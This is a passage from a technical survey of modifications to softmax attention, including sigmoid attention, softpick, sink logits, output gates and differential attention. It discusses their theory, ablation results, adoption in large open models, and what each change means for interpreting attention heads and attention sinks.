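Ramapuram and colleagues prove that transformers with sigmoid attention can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of sequences to any desired accuracy, provided the function treats all positions alike. The proof adapts one that establishes the same result for softmax, in which attention layers give each token a value that identifies the whole sequence. A softmax layer can do this by computing the difference between the largest and smallest entries, while a sigmoid layer adds up the entries above a threshold. The sigmoid construction needs four heads per layer instead of two, and there is no fixed limit on how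 many layers it may need. The proof doesn't show whether training would find such a network.

Their other theorem bounds how much a layer's output can change when its input changes slightly. If all token vectors have length at most R, this sensitivity grows no faster than R² with sigmoid attention. With softmax, some inputs make it grow at least as fast as R² exp(cR²) for a positive constant c. The difference is smaller for long texts, because the sigmoid bound includes a factor equal to n times the largest possible weight, and this factor can reach n. With b = −log n, limiting the logits keeps the factor from growing with length, but the factor is then exponential in that limit. Both bounds describe the worst case. In direct measurements, sigmoid attention was also less sensitive than softmax, but the difference was far smaller than exponential.

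In *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026), Sadashivaiah, Dasoulas and colleagues at Merck tested stability in models of gene activity, where each token is a gene and each sequence is a cell. A gene may respond to many others at once, so competition between tokens makes little biological sense. The researchers trained models with 160 million parameters on 8,192-token sequences without gradient clipping, a standard safeguard that limits the size of each update. The softmax model broke down after about 55,000 steps, when logits in its first layer grew from around 20 to 230 million. The sigmoid model completed all 80,000 steps.

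They attribute the difference partly to the sigmoid's derivative, which never exceeds 0.25. But softmax derivatives never exceed 0.25 in magnitude either, since they are aⱼ(1 − aⱼ) for the token's own logit and −aⱼaₖ for another token's. The remaining difference is that changing one logit affects every weight in softmax but only that token's weight in sigmoid attention. With ordinary clipping, both kinds of model trained smoothly at 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, and the sigmoid model had lower error on all six held-out datasets. These models see the whole sequence at once and fill in hidden genes, so the result may not carry over to language models that predict the next token.

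### Learning from fewer examples

In *Sigmoid Self-Attention is Better than Softmax Self-Attention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) make a statistical argument that treats a head's output as a mixture of simple functions, or experts, as the later theory of output gates also does. In their version, each expert is weighted by the sigmoid of a quadratic function of the input. They assume that the data come from such a mixture with added Gaussian noise and that the learner fits a model with more experts than the true one, so several fitted experts can match the same true expert.

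A value vector is a linear function of its token, so linear experts are the closest match to real attention. Estimating them within an error ε may take exponentially many examples with a softmax mixture, as in the theory of output gates. A sigmoid mixture needs only about ε^(−2) if at least one of the duplicated experts has a weight that varies with the input. If all of them have constant weights, the sigmoid may also need exponentially many. For experts with a ReLU or similar non-linearity, the two methods need the same number of examples when the weights are constant. Otherwise, the sigmoid needs ε^(−2) and softmax needs ε^(−4).

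The assumptions limit what this says about language models:

- Each expert has its own parameters, whereas all the tokens in a real head share the same query, key and value matrices. The theory also covers only a single head.
- In the favourable case, the sigmoid result measures the distance to the best-fitting model with surplus experts, which need not be the true model. The softmax result measures the distance to the true experts, so the two counts aren't strictly comparable.
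- As with output gates, the theorem is about recovering parameters, not about how well a model predicts.

Yan and colleagues also trained two language models with 1 billion parameters, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid, using ALiBi and a context of 2,048 tokens. Both averaged 56.2 percent on six tests, which gives no sign that either learns better from the same data. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) argues for softmax, using a regression task in which only one token in the sequence matters.

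### Softpick: weights of exactly zero

A sigmoid weight can be tiny but never zero. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, proposed a function that sets some weights to exactly zero and keeps a form of normalisation:

aⱼ = max(exp(sⱼ) − 1, 0) / (|exp(s₁) − 1| + … + |exp(sₙ) − 1|)

A token with a logit of zero or less gets zero weight, but a negative logit still adds to the denominator. The weights can therefore sum to anything from zero to one. In Case B every weight is zero, so the head is silent. In Case A the relevant token gets a weight of 1 and the others get zero.

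Case A favors softpick because the irrelevant logits are exactly zero. If they were −4, each irrelevant token would still have a weight of zero but would add 0.98 to the denominator, so the relevant token's weight would fall from 1 to 0.131. With 10,000 such tokens, it would be 0.015. Under softmax, lowering the irrelevant logits from 0 to −4 raises the relevant token's weight from 0.129 to 0.890. Softpick removes the noise but can also shrink the signal, especially in longer texts. Zuhri and colleagues call this problem underscoring.

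They first tried leaving negative logits out of the denominator. Tokens with negative logits then received no training signal, and the model gradually fell behind softmax, perhaps because some heads got stuck at zero. Attention sinks also remained. The absolute values in the final formula restore the signal unless all the logits for a query token are negative. In that case, small changes to the logits leave every weight at zero, so the head learns nothing from that token. Miller raised the same objection to clipped softmax.

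Zuhri and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 340 million parameters on 52 billion tokens and with 1.8 billion parameters on 104 billion tokens.

| | 340M, softmax | 340M, softpick | 1.8B, softmax | 1.8B, softpick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads with a sink | 63.4% | 0% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Weights that are exactly zero | 4.5% | 99.3% | 4.3% | 95.6% |
| Largest hidden value | 240 | 45 | 371 | 102 |
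| Perplexity on WikiText | 23.9 | 24.3 | 15.1 | 17.9 |
| Average accuracy on four tests | 61.7% | 61.9% | 71.5% | 67.6% |

The smaller softpick model's training error is only 0.004 higher than softmax's. At 1.8 billion parameters the gap is 0.12, several times larger than any improvement from a sink logit or value gate in Wang's experiments. The larger model also did worse than softmax on all four tests. Zuhri and colleagues used the same training settings for both functions, so better settings might narrow the gap, but they suspect that underscoring partly causes it.

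The sink rate of zero should be interpreted carefully because Zuhri and colleagues count a sink when the average weight on the first token exceeds a fixed threshold, and softpick weights often add up to far less than one. Kim and colleagues analysed the released 340-million-parameter models using both the raw weights and each token's share of the total, and confirmed that attention is much less concentrated on sinks with softpick. The change comes mainly from the logits the model learns, since replacing softmax with softpick in an already trained model had a much smaller effect.

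Exact zeros haven't made it easier to find facts in long texts. When the smaller models had to retrieve a passkey hidden in about 2,000 tokens of text, softpick was correct 91 percent of the time and softmax 97 percent. At about 4,200 tokens, just beyond the training length, the figures were 66.5 and 70.5 percent. Zuhri and colleagues tried to offset underscoring by scaling up the logits in longer texts, but this didn't help retrieval much and made predictions worse.

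Softpick may also start training badly, as the title of *Underscoring the Problem: Why Softpick Fails at Initialization* (2026) indicates. Logits are close to zero at initialization, and for small s, exp(s) − 1 is roughly s. The weights are then ratios of tiny random numbers, so about half the tokens get zero weight and the rest get very uneven weights. Softmax would start with nearly equal weights.

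*Screening Is Enough* (2026) combines exact zeros with independent scoring. Its model, Multiscreen, scales every query and key to length one, so their dot product lies between −1 and 1. It converts each product separately into a relevance value, which is zero if the match is too weak. Because there is no shared denominator, rejected tokens can't weaken accepted ones. The formula also needs no adjustment for sequence length. The accepted tokens can still add up to a large total, as in sigmoid attention.

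## Use in large production models

Developers of several large open models have adopted sink logits or output gates. OpenAI added a sink logit to every head of its two gpt-oss models. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), this lets a head attend to no tokens. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash follows the gpt-oss design (*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, 2026), and DeepSeek (2026) uses the same formula in both sizes of DeepSeek-V4.

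Other developers chose output gates. In *Qwen3-Next*, Alibaba Cloud's Qwen team announced a model with gates in the quarter of its layers that still use standard attention. The Chinese company StepFun gave each head a single gate, as described in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026).

| Model | Parameters (active per token) | Training tokens | Change | Stated reason | Published ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
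| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8B (5.1B) | "trillions" | Sink logit per head | Lets a head ignore every token | None in the architecture section |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9B (3.6B) | "trillions" | Sink logit per head | Same | Same |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 309B (15B) | 27T | Sink logit per head | Keeps quality high when most layers see only nearby text | Yes, in a 32B model |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T (49B) | 33T | Sink logit per head | Lets a head's total weight approach zero | None in the architecture section |
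| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284B (13B) | 32T | Sink logit per head | Same | Same |
| Qwen3-Next | 80B (3B) | 15T | Output gates in 12 of 48 layers | Fewer low-rank problems, sinks and massive activations; numerical stability | None in the announcement |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 196B (11B) | 17.2T | One output gate per head | Absorbs unused weight in short windows at little cost | Yes, in a 100B model |

It is unclear whether Qwen3-Next has one gate per head or one per dimension. Qiu and colleagues state that it uses their most effective output gate, which in their tests was the version with one gate per dimension. But *SlimQwen* (2026), which prunes a model with the same two kinds of layer, gives a formula with one gate per head. Based on the dimensions on Qwen's model page, one gate per head would add about 0.4 million parameters and one per dimension about 101 million, a small share of the model's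 80 billion.

Second-hand accounts suggest that the Qwen line has kept the gate and that Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot, also uses output gates. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 as repeating three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention with a fixed-size memory, followed by one gated attention layer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a sigmoid output gate in Qwen3.5's full-attention layers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports output gates in 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers.

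All the models in the table keep softmax. Long training runs with differential attention have mainly used smaller models, such as the 3.8-billion-parameter hybrid that Microsoft and Stanford researchers trained on 5 trillion tokens. Motif Technologies also chose a grouped form of it for the design in *Motif 3*. The 30-billion-parameter run with version 2 of differential attention was an experiment by its inventors. Ramapuram and colleagues trained research models of up to 7 billion parameters with sigmoid attention.

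### Comparisons from developers

Xiaomi published the most useful ablation of a sink logit. It trained four dense 32-billion-parameter models, each on 250 billion tokens. In one model, every layer could attend to all earlier text. In the others, some layers could attend only to the most recent 128 or 512 tokens. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, TriviaQA tests factual knowledge, and MATH consists of competition problems.

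| Attention | MMLU | BBH | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full in every layer, no sink logit | 57.3 | 54.7 | 53.2 | 34.2 | 9.5 | 41.8 |
| 128-token windows, no sink logit | 54.9 | 52.4 | 52.8 | 36.9 | 8.9 | 41.2 |
| 128-token windows, sink logit | 58.3 | 56.1 | 53.7 | 36.9 | 10.3 | 43.1 |
| 512-token windows, sink logit | 58.3 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 37.9 | 10.0 | 43.2 |

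The sink logit raised the average by 1.9 points with 128-token windows. The gain was largest on BBH, at 3.7 points, and GSM8K did not improve. Xiaomi reports no repeated runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Part of this gain may come from fixing a problem that the windows cause. Once a text is longer than 128 tokens, a head in a window layer can no longer attend to the first token, its usual sink, and the sink logit serves as a replacement. Xiaomi didn't train a model with a sink logit and full attention in every layer, so the comparison doesn't show whether a head that can always attend to the first token would gain as much from the sink logit.

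The sink logit also works better with short windows, where fewer tokens are visible. In a 128-token window with a sink logit of 5, irrelevant tokens at a logit of −4 have a total weight of only 0.016, however long the whole text is.

After further training, Xiaomi's model with 128-token windows and a sink logit also averaged 46.3 on three sets of difficult reasoning problems, compared with 42.4 for full attention. But Xiaomi doesn't report these scores, or scores on long texts, for the version without the sink logit. Window width matters on long texts. Of two models with sink logits, the one with 128-token windows scored 34.4 on MRCR, a long-context test, and the one with 512-token windows scored 19.6.

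StepFun compared one output gate per head with a learned sink token that doesn't depend on the input, using a model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active for each token. Both versions had the same pattern of attention windows. The version with gates scored 0.9 to 3.1 points higher on each of the six tests and averaged 64.4, compared with 62.5 for the version with the sink token.

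This comparison favours the gate over the sink token, but it doesn't measure the benefit of letting heads stay silent, because StepFun reports no model that lacks both. StepFun describes the gate as a sink token that depends on the data, which could explain why it performed better. The gate may also help for reasons unrelated to silence, since Qiu and colleagues got much of their improvement from versions that left sinks in place.

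In StepFun's tests with a 30-billion-parameter model, increasing the number of query heads in the window layers from 32 to 48 had an effect of similar size, raising the average score after pretraining from 53.6 to 55.7. Step 3.5 Flash has both the gates and extra query heads.

MiniMax tested a sink logit but decided against it. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* explains that the logit was left out because it did not consistently improve perplexity, first-token sinks remained, and it added parameters and was complex to implement.

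### Why adoption is weak evidence

The models in the table differ from their predecessors in many ways at once. Qwen3-Next replaces three-quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, doubles the size of each remaining attention head and changes the normalisation. Alibaba Cloud reports that mixing the two kinds of layer works better than using either alone, but that comparison doesn't test the gate. DeepSeek-V4 compresses groups of earlier tokens into single entries, replaces the usual residual connections and uses a different optimiser. A high benchmark score for either model is therefore almost no evidence of what its change to softmax attention contributes.

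Rizwan and colleagues chose not to compare released models because those models differ in data, scale and training budget as well as in design. They instead trained four models of about 1 million parameters each. Gating had removed attention sinks in larger models but didn't in these, so models this small can't replace the missing comparisons between large ones.

The other changes can also create a need for abstention that an ordinary transformer wouldn't have. In DeepSeek-V4, the same vector is both an entry's key and its value, and the model normalises each compressed entry just before the attention step, so an entry can't easily combine a strong key with a tiny value, as ordinary sinks do. A head could still use an entry as a sink if its output matrix mapped that entry's value to almost nothing, but a sink logit is a simpler way to stay silent. DeepSeek doesn't give this as a reason for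 using sink logits.

Developers may also adopt these changes for reasons other than better selection of relevant tokens. Alibaba Cloud emphasises numerical stability and says that stable small experiments are more reliable guides to large runs. StepFun emphasises that its gates add almost no delay. Easier compression could be another reason, since OpenAI stores most of gpt-oss's parameters at 4.25 bits each and DeepSeek stores most of its keys and values in 8 bits. Neither company links compression to the sink logit when describing its architecture.

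A developer doesn't need strong evidence to adopt a change this small. The sink logits in gpt-oss-120b add only 2,304 parameters, one for each of 64 heads in 36 layers. The decisions also weren't independent, since Xiaomi and DeepSeek both cite OpenAI's design and StepFun cites the gating study by Qiu and colleagues. Adoption by five developers is therefore weaker support for these methods than five separate discoveries would be.

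### What the sink logits in gpt-oss absorb

Released weights allow a more direct test of whether a large model uses its sink logits. Wang measured attention in gpt-oss-20b on eight 1,024-token passages from Wikipedia. The model has 12 layers with 128-token windows and 12 with full attention. The last column gives the average length of the first token's value vector divided by the average for tokens from the fifth onwards.

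| Layers | Weight on the sink logit | First token's share of the remaining weight | Relative length of first token's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128-token windows | 48% | 0.3% | 0.98 |
| Full attention | 34% | 6.4% | 1.31 |

The sink logits take more than a third of all attention weight, so the model clearly uses them. The average sink logit in a layer ranges from 1.1 to 4.1, which makes the extra term in the denominator roughly 3 to 60, compared with 1 in Miller's formula. The sink logits are larger in the full-attention layers, even though they receive less weight there. This fits the formula, since a head that attends to more tokens needs a higher threshold.

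The window layers show no sign of a first-token sink. Wang found that the first token gets 0.3 percent of the attention weight in these layers, less than the roughly 0.5 percent it would get on average from uniform attention, even after accounting for the many query tokens that can't attend to it. In the full-attention layers, its share is roughly nine times the 0.7 percent or so that uniform attention would give it. Six of these layers give it between 9 and 17 percent.

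Wang argues that those six layers read the first token for its content, because its value vector there is 1.1 to 2.9 times the usual length, whereas a sink's is short. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* also found that first-token attention in gpt-oss-20b rises and falls between layers, and suggests that the alternating windows cause this. But it interprets the remaining attention as a way to add a constant vector to the head's output. Both explanations require a value vector well above zero, so its length doesn't distinguish them. Checking whether the vector changes from one text to another would be more informative.

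No version of gpt-oss-20b was trained without sink logits, so the evidence linking them to a first-token value vector of normal length comes partly from Wang's small matched models. At 350 million parameters, adding a sink logit cut the first token's share of the attention weight on real tokens from 11.1 to 0.7 percent and lengthened its value vector from 0.36 to 1.01 times the usual length. The 124-million-parameter model changed in the same way. gpt-oss-20b resembles the models with sink logits on both measures, except in the six layers that still attend to the first token.

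These measurements are good evidence that heads need somewhere to put unused weight, but weaker evidence that heads actually fall silent, because Wang reports only averages. If every head in the window layers gave the sink logit 48 percent of its weight for every query token, each output would be 52 percent of its usual length. This would be a fixed rescaling rather than abstention, and an output matrix about 1.9 times as large would cancel it. The same average could also come from heads that give the sink logit nearly all of their weight for half of their query tokens and almost none for the rest. The distribution matters because Bae and colleagues found only a limited range of total weights in their own models with sink logits.

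The share of weight on a sink logit doesn't measure its benefit. In the ordinary 15-billion-parameter model of Qiu and colleagues, the first token received 46.7 percent of attention, about as much as the sink logits receive in the window layers of gpt-oss-20b. The two models differ in too many ways for a close comparison, but the similar figures suggest that a sink logit may largely take over the first token's role in ordinary models. In Wang's small models, the weight on the sink logit rose with size, even as the improvement in prediction error shrank between 10 and 124 million parameters. Wang didn't test whether the sink logits improve prediction error in gpt-oss-20b.

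Passages of 1,024 tokens also do not show how well the sink logits work near the model's limit of 131,072 tokens. If all visible tokens had a logit of −4, a sink logit of 4.1 would take 76 percent of the weight at 1,024 tokens but only 2.5 percent at 131,072.

Wang also repeated the value-corruption test on six pretrained Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Vectors copied from values in other texts did more damage than random noise of the same length. In the largest model, at a dose of 0.4, they raised prediction error by 0.78, compared with 0.26 for the noise. This confirms that interference resembling real values can harm larger models, but not how much a gate or sink logit would help at this scale, because Wang added the interference artificially and none of the models has either feature.

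## How each change alters the reading of a head

In circuit analysis, researchers try to trace a model's behaviour to particular heads and other components, often starting from attention maps, which are plots of a head's attention weights. Several of the changes to softmax alter what these maps reveal about a head's output.

### Where a head looks and what it writes

Let V be the matrix that turns a visible token's vector xⱼ into its value vⱼ, and let O be the head's output matrix. Both are linear, so the head adds

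Oy = a₁OVx₁ + a₂OVx₂ + … + aₙOVxₙ

to the query token's vector. Each term comes from one visible token, and the terms add up exactly to the head's output. Elhage and colleagues built a method on this decomposition in 2021 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series by researchers at Anthropic. The query and key matrices determine where a head looks, and the OV circuit, which is the product OV, determines what it writes.

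The OV circuit is the same for every query token. If two query tokens give "keep" the same weight, "keep" adds the same vector to both. This makes a head easier to read but also limits it. Suppose a head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". It must then also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The Transformer Circuits Thread article reports that such errors are common in one-layer models.

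*Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) describes the attention pattern as the readable half of a head and the value path as the opaque half, and notes that sigmoid attention acts on the pattern. Sink logits also act on the pattern. A cleaner attention map therefore doesn't make it any easier to identify what a head writes.

### Why the weights alone mislead

A token with a large attention weight adds little to a head's output if its vector is tiny, so *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured the length of each token's whole term, aⱼOVxⱼ, instead of its weight. When BERT ran on 992 Wikipedia passages, the marker that separates paragraphs received a lot of attention but contributed little, because heads that gave it more weight tended to give it a shorter vector. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for this marker and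 −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This supports the older idea that attention to the marker is a way for a head to do nothing.

BERT also reduces the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors, which an attention map can't show. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector length was 0.75, but frequency had almost no correlation with attention weight (0.06).

Vector lengths don't account for direction, so a thousand short vectors that point the same way can together contribute more to the output than one long vector. Under softmax, the lengths also depend on an arbitrary zero point for the values. Because the weights total one, adding a vector c to every value adds c to y. A model with an output bias could subtract Oc from that bias and behave as before, but every length in the analysis would change. Kobayashi and colleagues include BERT's value bias in each token's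 vector, so their measure divides a constant part of the output among the tokens.

### Whether attention explains a prediction

A broader dispute, over whether attention weights explain a model's prediction, began in 2019. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with an attention layer on top. On film reviews, the weights agreed only modestly with a measure of how strongly each word affected the prediction (a rank correlation of 0.37). Jain and Wallace also found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, moving the focus from "waste" to "was" left the network's score at 0.01.

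Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that nobody had trained a model to produce these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text, which leaves a lot of freedom when 179 weights feed into a single yes-or-no answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to produce different weights with similar predictions, then used the weights to guide a simpler network that saw each word without its context. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternatives, but on a set of medical records the scores were 0.931 and 0.932. They argue that attention can provide an explanation even if other explanations are possible.

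*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions why researchers would use attention to rank input words by importance when saliency methods are designed for that purpose.

Part of the disagreement arises because a recurrent network mixes neighbouring words into each position's vector before the attention layer, so a weight on a position isn't a weight on one word. When Jain and Wallace used an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

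Transformers have the same problem in every layer after the first. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to a seemingly unrelated "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written information about Zambia into the vector for "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. Someone who looked only at the words would have dismissed this weight as attention noise. None of the changes to softmax prevents this mistake, because the information is already in xⱼ when the head receives it.

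In circuit analysis, the decomposition gives exactly what a head adds, given the vectors it receives. Finding out whether that addition affects the prediction requires an intervention. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how the dispute led researchers towards removing heads and measuring the damage.

### What a token adds and what happens without it

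Even within one head, a token's term in the sum isn't the same as its effect. If an ordinary softmax head ignores token k, every other weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − aₖ), and the head's output changes by

aₖ / (1 − aₖ) × (y − vₖ)

If vₖ equals the average y, ignoring the token changes nothing, however large its weight. An attention sink with a weight of 0.99 and a value of zero adds nothing to the output, but ignoring it would make the output 100 times as large. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure correctly shows that a sink adds little, but it doesn't show how much the sink reduces the output.

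The table applies the same algebra to each design. Its entries follow from the formulas, so they don't depend on how training turns out. G is a diagonal matrix of gate values, and r is the size of the differential head's output before normalisation.

| Design | What token j adds | Effect on the other weights if the head ignores token k |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | aⱼOVxⱼ | Grow by 1/(1 − aₖ) |
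| Sink logit | aⱼOVxⱼ, with a total weight below one | Grow by 1/(1 − aₖ) |
| One output gate per head | g aⱼOVxⱼ | Grow by 1/(1 − aₖ) |
| One output gate per dimension | aⱼOGVxⱼ | Grow by 1/(1 − aₖ) |
| Value gate | aⱼgⱼOVxⱼ | Grow by 1/(1 − aₖ) |
| Differential, version 1 | (1 − λ₀)(aⱼ − λa′ⱼ)OVxⱼ / r | Both sets grow, and r changes |
| Differential, version 2 | (aⱼ − λa′ⱼ)OVxⱼ | Both sets grow |
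| Sigmoid, fixed bias | aⱼOVxⱼ | Stay the same |

### Sink logits and gates

A sink logit leaves the decomposition intact and adds one number that can be read directly, the weight on the sink. In an ordinary head, a weight of 0.9 on the first token shows that the head is nearly silent only if that token's value vector is close to zero, so a reader must check both. A sink has no value vector, so a weight of 0.9 on it means the head's output is a tenth of the softmax average over the real tokens. The sink also gives the values a fixed zero point, because adding a vector c to every value now adds c times the total weight on the real tokens to the output. That total varies between query tokens, so a constant bias can't cancel the change.

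*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained circuit in which a sink works as a readable threshold. The researchers trained small models on Python code with most weights fixed at zero, so that they could trace circuits by hand. In one model, a head detects whether a list is nested and therefore needs two closing brackets. Its query grows with the nesting depth. The query's match with the keys is far below the sink in a flat list, so the head stays silent, and far above it in a nested list, so the head promotes a second bracket.

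If each head has one output gate, the reader only has to multiply the head's attention map by the gate's value g. Without this step, the map of a silent head looks just like that of an active one. The gate is also easier to explain than the weight on a sink logit, which depends on every visible key. If the query token's vector x is a sum of known features, the gate's input w · x splits into one term per feature.

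With a gate per dimension, the head's output still splits exactly into one term per token, but OGV replaces OV. G holds the gate values, which change with the query token. Two query tokens that give "keep" the same weight can therefore receive different vectors from it, and no single matrix describes what the head writes. For a head with 128 dimensions, OGV is the sum of 128 fixed matrices, each multiplied by its own gate value.

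The same flexibility can correct the error with "keep". The query token "in" could open a dimension that writes "mind", and "at" could open one that writes "bay". A single gate per head can't do this, because it scales both effects together. In the 15-billion-parameter model of Qiu and colleagues, one gate per head improved perplexity almost nine-tenths as much as one gate per dimension, so the model got most of the benefit while keeping a fixed OV circuit in each head.

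Giving each dimension its own gate might still make heads easier to read in another way. In an ordinary head, any invertible change of coordinates between V and O leaves their product the same, so a single dimension of the value vector has no meaning of its own. A gate on each dimension removes most of this freedom, but experiments would have to show whether training then gives the dimensions meanings that people can name. The closest evidence is from Oskin, who instead applied a sigmoid to each dimension of the value vector and added training pressure to make the dimensions selective. In models with 125 million parameters, 44 to 62 percent of the dimensions became detectors for particular kinds of context. Ordinary gated models lack that extra pressure, and Oskin trained each design only once.

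With a value gate, two positions that give a token the same attention weight still receive the same contribution from it, because gⱼ depends only on the token being read. But that contribution is no longer a linear function of the token's vector.

### Signed weights

In a differential head, the effect of a weight's sign depends on the OV circuit. A negative weight on "John" makes the name less likely if the circuit copies names, but more likely if it suppresses them. Interpreting the head also requires explaining two sets of attention logits, but both sets share the same values, so the head still has only one OV circuit.

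Version 1's normalisation makes every term depend on all the others through r. Suppose all values have length one and point in unrelated directions, λ is 0.8 and the second set of weights is uniform. Before normalisation, the output has a length of about 0.128 in Case A (one relevant token and 1,000 irrelevant ones) and about 0.006 in Case B (1,001 irrelevant tokens). Normalising both to the same length enlarges the terms about 20 times as much in Case B as in Case A. Equal weights in two maps can therefore represent very different contributions.

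A researcher can still record r for each query token and divide by it to get terms that add up correctly. But those terms don't predict the effect of removing a token, because r would change too. Ye and colleagues left this division out of version 2, so each term is again a signed weight times a fixed OV circuit. λ varies with the query token in version 2, so calculating the weights requires its value for each query token.

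### Weights without competition

With sigmoid attention and a fixed bias, ignoring token k changes the head's output by exactly −aₖvₖ, so the token's term in the output sum equals its effect on the output. This isn't true of any of the softmax designs.

Sigmoid attention would remove a limitation that Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe in their method in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They split each logit into interactions between features of the query token and features of the visible token. But a softmax weight also depends on the logits of all the other tokens, and they have no automatic way to find which of those matter. A sigmoid weight depends only on its own logit, so explaining the logit also explains the weight.

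This independence fails if the bias is −log n and n is the actual number of tokens, because removing a token then slightly raises all the other weights. The optional hybrid-norm of Ramapuram and colleagues also makes the terms depend on one another. Even without these, the independence applies only to blocking a token inside one head, because deleting a word from the text also shifts the positions of later words and changes the vectors that earlier layers produce.

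Later heads may also compensate when earlier ones stop attending, as Kamath and colleagues suspect happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had to alter many heads at once to change the model's behaviour, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all other heads.

A head's computation can also depend on tokens competing for attention. In the bracket circuit of Gao and colleagues, an earlier head attends to all tokens equally and so calculates the share of them that are opening brackets, which the model uses to measure nesting depth. As they predicted, a very long nested list diluted this share and made the model leave out the second closing bracket. The same trick worked on ordinary models of similar ability. A sigmoid head with a fixed bias and equal logits would count the opening brackets instead of calculating their share, so extra tokens wouldn't dilute the signal.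 A reader who assumed the head was averaging would misread its output.

### One attention map, two designs

In Case A, the same map can mislead in one design but not in another. Suppose one head has an output gate and the other is a version 2 differential head with a λ of 0.8 and a uniform second set of weights. Their softmax maps are identical if the reader plots only the differential head's first set of weights.

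Suppose also that all values have length one, and that the irrelevant values share a component of length 0.3 unrelated to the relevant value. The rest of each irrelevant value points in a different direction, and these parts nearly cancel. The table shows the result before multiplication by the output matrix.

| | Gate at 0.9 | Gate at 0.05 | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax map: relevant / irrelevant | 0.129 / 0.871 | 0.129 / 0.871 | 0.129 / 0.871 |
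| Effective weight: relevant / irrelevant | 0.116 / 0.784 | 0.006 / 0.044 | 0.128 / 0.072 |
| Length from the relevant token | 0.116 | 0.006 | 0.128 |
| Length from the irrelevant tokens' shared component | 0.235 | 0.013 | 0.021 |

The brightest cell in the map, which belongs to the relevant token, correctly identifies the main contributor to the differential head's output but not to the gated head's. The relevant token's contribution to the differential head is six times as long as the irrelevant tokens' shared component. In the gated head, that shared component is twice as long as the relevant token's contribution at either gate setting, and at 0.05 the head's total output is also very small.

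Of the gated and differential heads, only the gated head writes mostly irrelevant content, though a reader who adds up the weights might conclude that both do.

Plotting the effective weights corrects both mistakes, but it still doesn't show what would happen if the relevant token were removed. In the differential head, the irrelevant tokens' combined weight would nearly triple, from 0.072 to 0.2. With the gate at 0.9, it would rise only from 0.784 to 0.9.

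## What trained heads look like after the change

The formulas show how to calculate what a head adds, but training determines how the head uses attention. A head that can stay silent without a sink may still use one for another purpose.

### Two kinds of attention sink

A sink appears as a stripe in an attention map because nearly every token attends to it. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same stripe can come from two computations. A silencing sink has a value vector close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing to the tokens that attend to it. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary length, so the head adds nearly the same vector to every token.

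The length of the sink's value vector distinguishes the two. If a head puts 90 percent of its weight on one token and outputs zero, that token's value vector can be at most a ninth as long as the longest one in the text, because the other tokens share only 10 percent of the weight and can't cancel anything longer.

With a broadcast sink, the head's outputs are also all multiples of one vector, so a matrix with one output per row has a rank close to one. Adding the same vector to every token doesn't change the differences between tokens, so a broadcast sink needn't cause the over-mixing that Barbero and colleagues describe.

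Fesser and colleagues built a small task for each kind of sink, using sequences of 32 random vectors. In the silencing task, a single head had to add nothing to some tokens and cancel the vectors of others. The trained head gave a dedicated first token 99.3 percent of its attention when it had to add nothing and 1.2 percent when it had to cancel a vector. After multiplication by the output matrix, this first token's value vector was about 1/125 as long as an ordinary token's.

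In the broadcast task, a two-layer model must find the token that points furthest in a fixed direction and add a rotated copy of it to every token. The table shows the mean squared error after changes to the sink, which in this task is the selected token in the second layer.

| Change to the sink | Silencing task | Broadcast task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 |
| Value set to zero | 0.019 | 3.07 |
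| Value of another sequence's sink | 0.019 | 1.95 |
| Ordinary value from another sequence | 0.500 | 2.01 |
| Attention to the sink blocked | 0.144 | 2.27 |

The sink silences the head only because the sink's value vector is tiny. If an ordinary value vector replaces it, the head writes that vector wherever it should be silent.

In the broadcast task, swapping in another sequence's sink raised the error because the model broadcast that sequence's content instead. Measured against the correct answer for that content, the swap lowered the error from 1.91 to 0.23, while swapping in an ordinary value from the other sequence raised it to 2.12.

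The same swap in the first layer transferred almost none of the content, but setting that layer's sink to zero raised the task error to 4.37. A sink can therefore be essential to a computation without carrying the information it delivers.

### Sinks in trained image models

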